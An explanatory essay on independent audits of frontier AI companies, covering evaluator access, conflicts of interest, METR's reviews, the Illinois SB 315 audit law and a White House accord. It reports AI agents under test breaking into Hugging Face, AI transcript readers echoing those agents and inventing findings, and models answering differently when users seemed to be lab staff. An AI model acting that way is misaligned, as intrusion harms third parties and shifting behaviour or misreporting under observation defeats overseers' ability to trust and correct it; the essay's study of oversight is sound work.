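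An AI auditor could work in a similar space, testing a model without being able to take it away. The space would also have to keep the company from seeing the tests, since it could then train its model to pass them. For other work, the auditor could come to the company's offices or use a laptop that the company issues and monitors, so that the company's own security would apply. The company could also divide sensitive material among several audit teams, so that a leak from one would expose only part of it.

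These protections have drawbacks. Splitting the audit makes it harder to see the company as a whole, so the lead auditor would need every team's findings. Company laptops and accounts might also affect the results if they reveal to the model who is using it. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be on the staff of an AI laboratory.

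Technology may eventually let a company and its auditor keep their secrets from each other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software from OpenMined that runs an evaluation inside a protected area of a chip, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Even full access to files may not be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, which would make audits slower to staff and more expensive.

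### Evaluators with desks at the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Days later, OpenAI made a similar promise about publication and planned to let outside groups test models during training, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

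If Anthropic keeps its promise, the access would go well beyond AAL-1, which relies mostly on the company's own statements. It could support an AAL-2 audit and perhaps some AAL-3 work, depending on whether evaluators can follow a problem into parts of the company they had not planned to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* was published before these offers and does not grade them.

Some experts worry that evaluators who work beside a company's staff will start to think like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Chiodo raised the same concern about auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays and then have to criticise their friends. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on how such arrangements could work, suggests rotating evaluators to reduce this risk. It also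 warns that an assessment could lose independence or credibility if the developer has too much control over evaluators' notes and records.

### Who pays

Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor chosen and paid by its client may lose the next contract if it reports a serious problem. AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access.

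The danger is greater in frontier AI because there are few clients. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. Brundage and colleagues compare the safety policies of seven developers. An auditor that worked for all seven at equal fees, and had no other business, would get about 14% of its revenue from each, which is over the 10% limit and just under the 15% one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier auditing may need a higher limit, and note that auditors could stay below it more easily if they also had other kinds of clients.

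Brundage and colleagues also propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine and that audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Because so many experts have recently worked for AI companies, a former employee could still do a narrow technical job under an independent lead auditor. These rules would help, but the company would still pay for its own audit, so they also wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to fund audits.

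One alternative is for AI companies to pay into a shared fund. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start one. This would weaken the link between a particular report and a particular fee. But if the industry body also chose the evaluators, it could pass over anyone who was too critical of the industry. The November 2026 paper *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* treats collecting the money and selecting the evaluators as separate problems, which makes it easier to keep companies out of the selection.

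In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the outlet that published Stan's article, Anthropic itself was paying Faculty and acknowledged in the announcement that this was not how it should work.

### Who controls the report

An auditor also needs to be able to publish bad news. On 13 October 2026, Reuters reported, according to a summary by Stan, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Reuters cited two people who knew about the companies' talks with evaluators. Both companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take secrets to rivals. The two people said the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, weeks after promising to let evaluators work freely. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to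 have progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

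The report relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it, since the right to approve a report includes the right to block it. The policy would also work against rotating evaluators, which keeps them from getting too close to the company, because Anthropic has the most control over what newcomers publish.

Another idea under discussion was to ban evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. This would protect secrets, but if the ban applied to whole firms and not just individuals, an auditing firm could have only one frontier client at a time. That would bring auditors closer to the dependence that Brundage and colleagues blame for the failures at Enron and Wirecard.

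### What METR's reviews could establish

The best evidence about how outside scrutiny works comes from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR drafts of this argument, including an unredacted one. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's coauthors work at METR, so this classification is not entirely independent, but the review fits the paper's description of that level.

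In a later review, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on catastrophic risk from models automating research and development, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, alongside the original so that readers could compare them. An outside reviewer can therefore expose a weak argument and get the company to improve it. But a weak argument for safety does not show that a model is dangerous, and determining whether it is would take evidence from outside the report. This review also looks closest to AAL-1.

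METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot assessment, which covered the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. An AAL-1 audit of a public product could miss these agents entirely, so the scope was closer to AAL-2. But the assessment covered only one month, and AAL-2 is supposed to take several, so it probably falls between the two levels.

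### The price of one investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes in unusual detail what such work involves. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

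METR's team at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out that the evidence was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much larger set. To check how much was still missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages that the agents had sent and looked for each one in the transcripts. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Auditors can use this kind of check to test whether a company's evidence is complete, but it worked here only because METR had a separate record of the messages.

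METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models. That sum alone is within the $300,000–600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole AAL-1 audit. If the three investigators worked full-time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, their time would add about $107,000 at AVERI's budgeted cost per employee, for a total of about $507,000, not counting the time of OpenAI's staff. The AAL-1 estimate looks plausible for a short investigation of one incident, but it could be too low for a full audit that requires reading as much material.

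METR used most of the credits to have AI agents read the transcripts, because no team of people could have read them all in the time available. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The agents picked out passages for people to check and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

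The AI readers also created a conflict of interest because they were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the readers often accepted the attacking agents' view of events too readily. It did not catch them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. An auditor could reduce this risk by having another company's model check the work, if the audited company agreed to share its secrets with that company.

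OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and excluded its plans for preventing another incident. It could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and stated that none were important to its conclusions apart from those it had marked. That is a reasonable compromise, because readers know when the company has hidden something important even if they can't see what it was.

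METR refused a fee but was still under pressure, because it depended on OpenAI and other companies for future access. It admitted that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again, and that this had affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stood by its conclusions. An auditor that needs a company's permission for access has a reason to be lenient no matter who pays, but AVERI's remedies deal mostly with money.

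METR did not give the investigation an assurance level. The interviews and unredacted transcripts resemble AAL-2, but the short visits and limited scope are closer to AAL-1, which is probably the fairer grade overall. According to The Decoder, METR wants outsiders in a thorough investigation to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce what happened. It also wants them to be able to search the training data for signs of how often similar incidents had occurred before.

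## Getting companies to accept audits: markets, laws and who checks the auditors

METR could investigate OpenAI only because OpenAI gave it access. AVERI wants companies that refuse audits to face consequences, first from business customers, insurers, investors and government buyers, and then from the law.

### Customers, insurers and investors

A hospital choosing an AI model can't inspect the developer, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to try. Brundage and colleagues expect one audit to serve all of them. Developers that passed would win contracts from those that hadn't. Relying on a recognised audit would also give the hospital some legal protection, because it could show that it had been careful. Nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in using frontier AI, so a court might later find negligence in a decision that looked sensible at the time.

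Many American software firms already pay for SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on how a company protects data, because their business customers ask for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that extends this to AI. It is run by AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, an insurer that donates to AVERI, and it combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Its launch suggests that AICPA and AIUC expect customers to pay. But the service tests agents, and a frontier developer could sell a well-tested agent and still guard its model weights badly.

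Customers will also pay mostly to learn about harms to themselves. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its records, but has much less reason to pay for an audit of whether the developer's unreleased model could help somebody make a virus. Brundage and colleagues accept that safety and commercial confidence sometimes call for different kinds of audit. Customers also have little leverage if no leading developer has had a thorough audit, because they cannot switch to one that has.

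Insurers could charge unaudited developers more or refuse to cover them. An audit of a model would also help insurers set premiums for the businesses that build on it. Insurers backed safety testing in the 1890s, when electrical wiring was new and dangerous. Fire insurers helped fund a laboratory that grew into UL Solutions, a product-testing company where one of the paper's coauthors works. Those insurers had many fires to learn from, whereas the worst AI accidents may have no precedent, which would make their risk harder to price.

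Some insurers have responded to this uncertainty by excluding harm from AI altogether, and an insurer that won't pay for an accident has no reason to care how likely it is. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly, and to buy from frontier companies only if they have explicit cover for AI risks. That would get insurers to cover ordinary accidents again. It would help less with catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what any policy would pay.

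Investors have a simpler reason to want audits, which is to find out whether a company is heading for an expensive accident. But they also gain if the company beats its rivals to market, so they may not press very hard for audits.

Governments are also large customers. Brundage and colleagues want them to make audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence. A government could do this without regulating the whole industry, but the condition would apply only to companies that wanted to sell to it.

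All of these routes are plausible, but there is still little evidence that they work for frontier AI. Politicians took the biggest steps towards compulsory or routine audits in 2026.

### Illinois requires an audit

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The bill had AI companies' backing and passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, Governing reported.

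New York's legislature had earlier passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was removed during months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* partly attributes the bill's passage to a key participant in the debate suddenly changing position.

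The first American bills AVERI endorsed were two others in Illinois, HB 4705 and SB 3261. The endorsement shows what AVERI wanted from the state, but it is not evidence that AVERI got SB 315 passed. A more obvious explanation is that two of the companies the law would bind supported it. That also fits the findings of *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, which found that the strictest state proposals had failed to gain traction, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

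The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, such a company must have a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with a very capable model and few sales would escape the Illinois audit, but AVERI's capability-based definition would include it.

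The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. From then on, the company must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The auditor needs proven competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That would stop an auditor from owning shares in its client, but the developer would still choose and pay its own auditor.

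The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The public will therefore see part of the report even when it is unfavourable, which voluntary assessments do not guarantee.

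Only the attorney general can enforce the act. A large developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also the low end of AVERI's cost estimate for an AAL-2 audit, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for an audit that thorough. Bad publicity and the prospect of repeated lawsuits probably matter more than the fine.

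### A narrower audit than AVERI's

SB 315 requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain, for example, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights. The auditor checks whether the company follows its framework and meets the act's other duties, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours.

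This is much less than AVERI proposes. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that the auditor does not have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If a company promises to test its biological weapons filter every three months and runs the tests on time, it has kept its promise, even if the filter is easy to get past. Under AVERI's plan, the auditor would also measure how well the filter works and compare it with good practice elsewhere.

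Grading companies against their own promises also rewards those that promise less. The centre quotes one existing commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can't break because "may" commits it to nothing. A company that sets strict limits risks a public report that lists its failures, while a vaguer rival gets a report with none. The act reduces this problem by specifying topics that every framework must cover, but a company can cover a topic without saying anything precise enough to check.

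Lawyers describe the audit somewhat differently. Crowell says that it will examine models' risks and the measures against them. The law firm Cooley, which offers to help companies prepare, says that AI audits require companies to demonstrate that their measures work. The duty to assess internal controls leaves some room for this broader reading, because an auditor might reasonably judge a control inadequate if it never stops anything. How far the audits go will depend partly on how the first auditors interpret the act and how hard their clients push back.

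The act also covers fewer harms than AVERI's audit would. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI carries out with little human oversight, or a model that escapes control. AVERI's audit would also cover lesser harms, such as ordinary fraud and dependence on chatbots, which would rarely come near the Illinois threshold.

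The Illinois law is closer to AVERI's approach than to a simple product test in how it treats models that companies use internally. According to Cooley, a developer's framework must assess catastrophic risks from these models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months. An auditor therefore has a reason to ask about a powerful model that has not been released to customers.

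### Are there enough auditors?

NetChoice and the other trade groups called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or authoritative safety standards. They are mostly right on the facts. In September 2026, two months after Pritzker signed the law, Krywko still found no standard for a rigorous AI audit and a shortage of people qualified to do one. SB 315 requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but few exist for frontier AI.

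The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will itself encourage people to develop the skills. This is fairly convincing, since few firms would train specialists for work that no one had to buy. The center also argues that the audit is modest enough to be feasible. That is true, but the features that make the audit easy to carry out also limit what anyone can learn from it.

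Illinois left almost 18 months between the signing and the first audits. That is probably enough time for accountants and security firms to learn how to compare a company's conduct with a written framework, since they already do similar work in other fields. It may not be enough for specialists to settle their disputes over how to judge whether a model is dangerous. The trade groups' objection is therefore stronger against AVERI's proposal than against the law they opposed.

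Whoever writes the first widely used standards will strongly influence what the Illinois law means in practice. The centre suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance. AVERI and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum are also well placed to shape those standards, because AEF-1 already exists and auditors will need a standard to cite in 2028.

### Who would check the auditors

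AVERI prefers private auditors to government ones, which makes supervision important because a weak auditor could certify a careless company. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the US nonprofit that inspects financial auditors. The new body would write standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

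This body would also face the hiring problem, since judging an audit of a frontier model takes people who could have done the audit themselves. It would need fewer of them, though, because it could inspect only a sample of audits. The main benefit is that fear of losing accreditation gives auditors a reason to report bad news even if their clients would prefer otherwise.

Accreditation would come in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities, so a firm could qualify to examine information security without expertise in biological risks. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality, which could start before a government created an overseer.

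Brundage and colleagues also propose safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who test systems in good faith. Someone looking for flaws in a model may have to break the developer's terms of use, and the threat of a lawsuit or a closed account could deter them. The protection would apply only to auditors who followed established best practices. They add that it must not create a gap in liability. Blanket immunity could leave victims with no one to sue after a negligent audit.

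California's SB 813 would create another way to approve auditors. In the version that a California Assembly committee analysed, a state agency would designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess whether AI systems substantially exceed the legal minimum and achieve demonstrable safety results. That standard is higher than the one in Illinois, where the auditor assesses whether a company has substantially met the minimum.

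A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the job to a new under secretary in the Department of Commerce. The under secretary would license and oversee the verifiers and set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, with 180 days to make each set of rules (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). Minimum requirements would address the biggest weakness of SB 315, because a company could no longer pass by promising very little. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes the bill because outside experts would make the technical decisions, so the law would not go out of date as models changed. Dean Ball, one of AVERI's advisers, listed the foundation as an affiliation on the 2026 paper.

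In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. FINRA supervises brokers directly, whereas the PCAOB supervises the accountants who check other companies. A body like FINRA could start sooner because the AI companies would set it up themselves, but they could also shape the tests, which AVERI wants to prevent.

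### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

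The accord is more ambitious than SB 315 in one way, because the outsider must assess whether the controls work. But it has no legal force. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, lawmakers may eventually want to turn the measures into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they need, which the companies will write. The auditors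 have no deadline for finishing their work.

Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise with either a thorough investigation or a brief review by the consultants who designed its controls. Desai would require minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues had asked for much the same in January.

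Schellman sells AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour established, accredited firms. So would A-LIGN, the audit firm behind Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary that calls for rules on the accord's auditors. The commentary argues that a credible market would protect the public, as well as protecting good auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Such rules may do both, but they can also keep out good new auditors and raise prices. Readers can easily confirm for themselves that the definitions are missing from the accord, without trusting either firm.

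Even a well-qualified auditor may achieve little if the company can ignore the report. Miranda Bogen, a specialist in AI governance, has said that audits must be able to change how companies behave. SB 315 gives audits some power to do this, because the attorney general receives the report and can sue. Cooley warns developers that an audit could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court. This legal risk gives companies a reason to fix problems before the auditor comes, although it may also encourage lawyers to argue over the report's wording.

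Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company acts on the auditor's findings. If fixing a fault meant delaying a profitable model, the committee would have to put safety ahead of the company's short-term income. If it didn't, the accord would give no regulator the power to overrule it.
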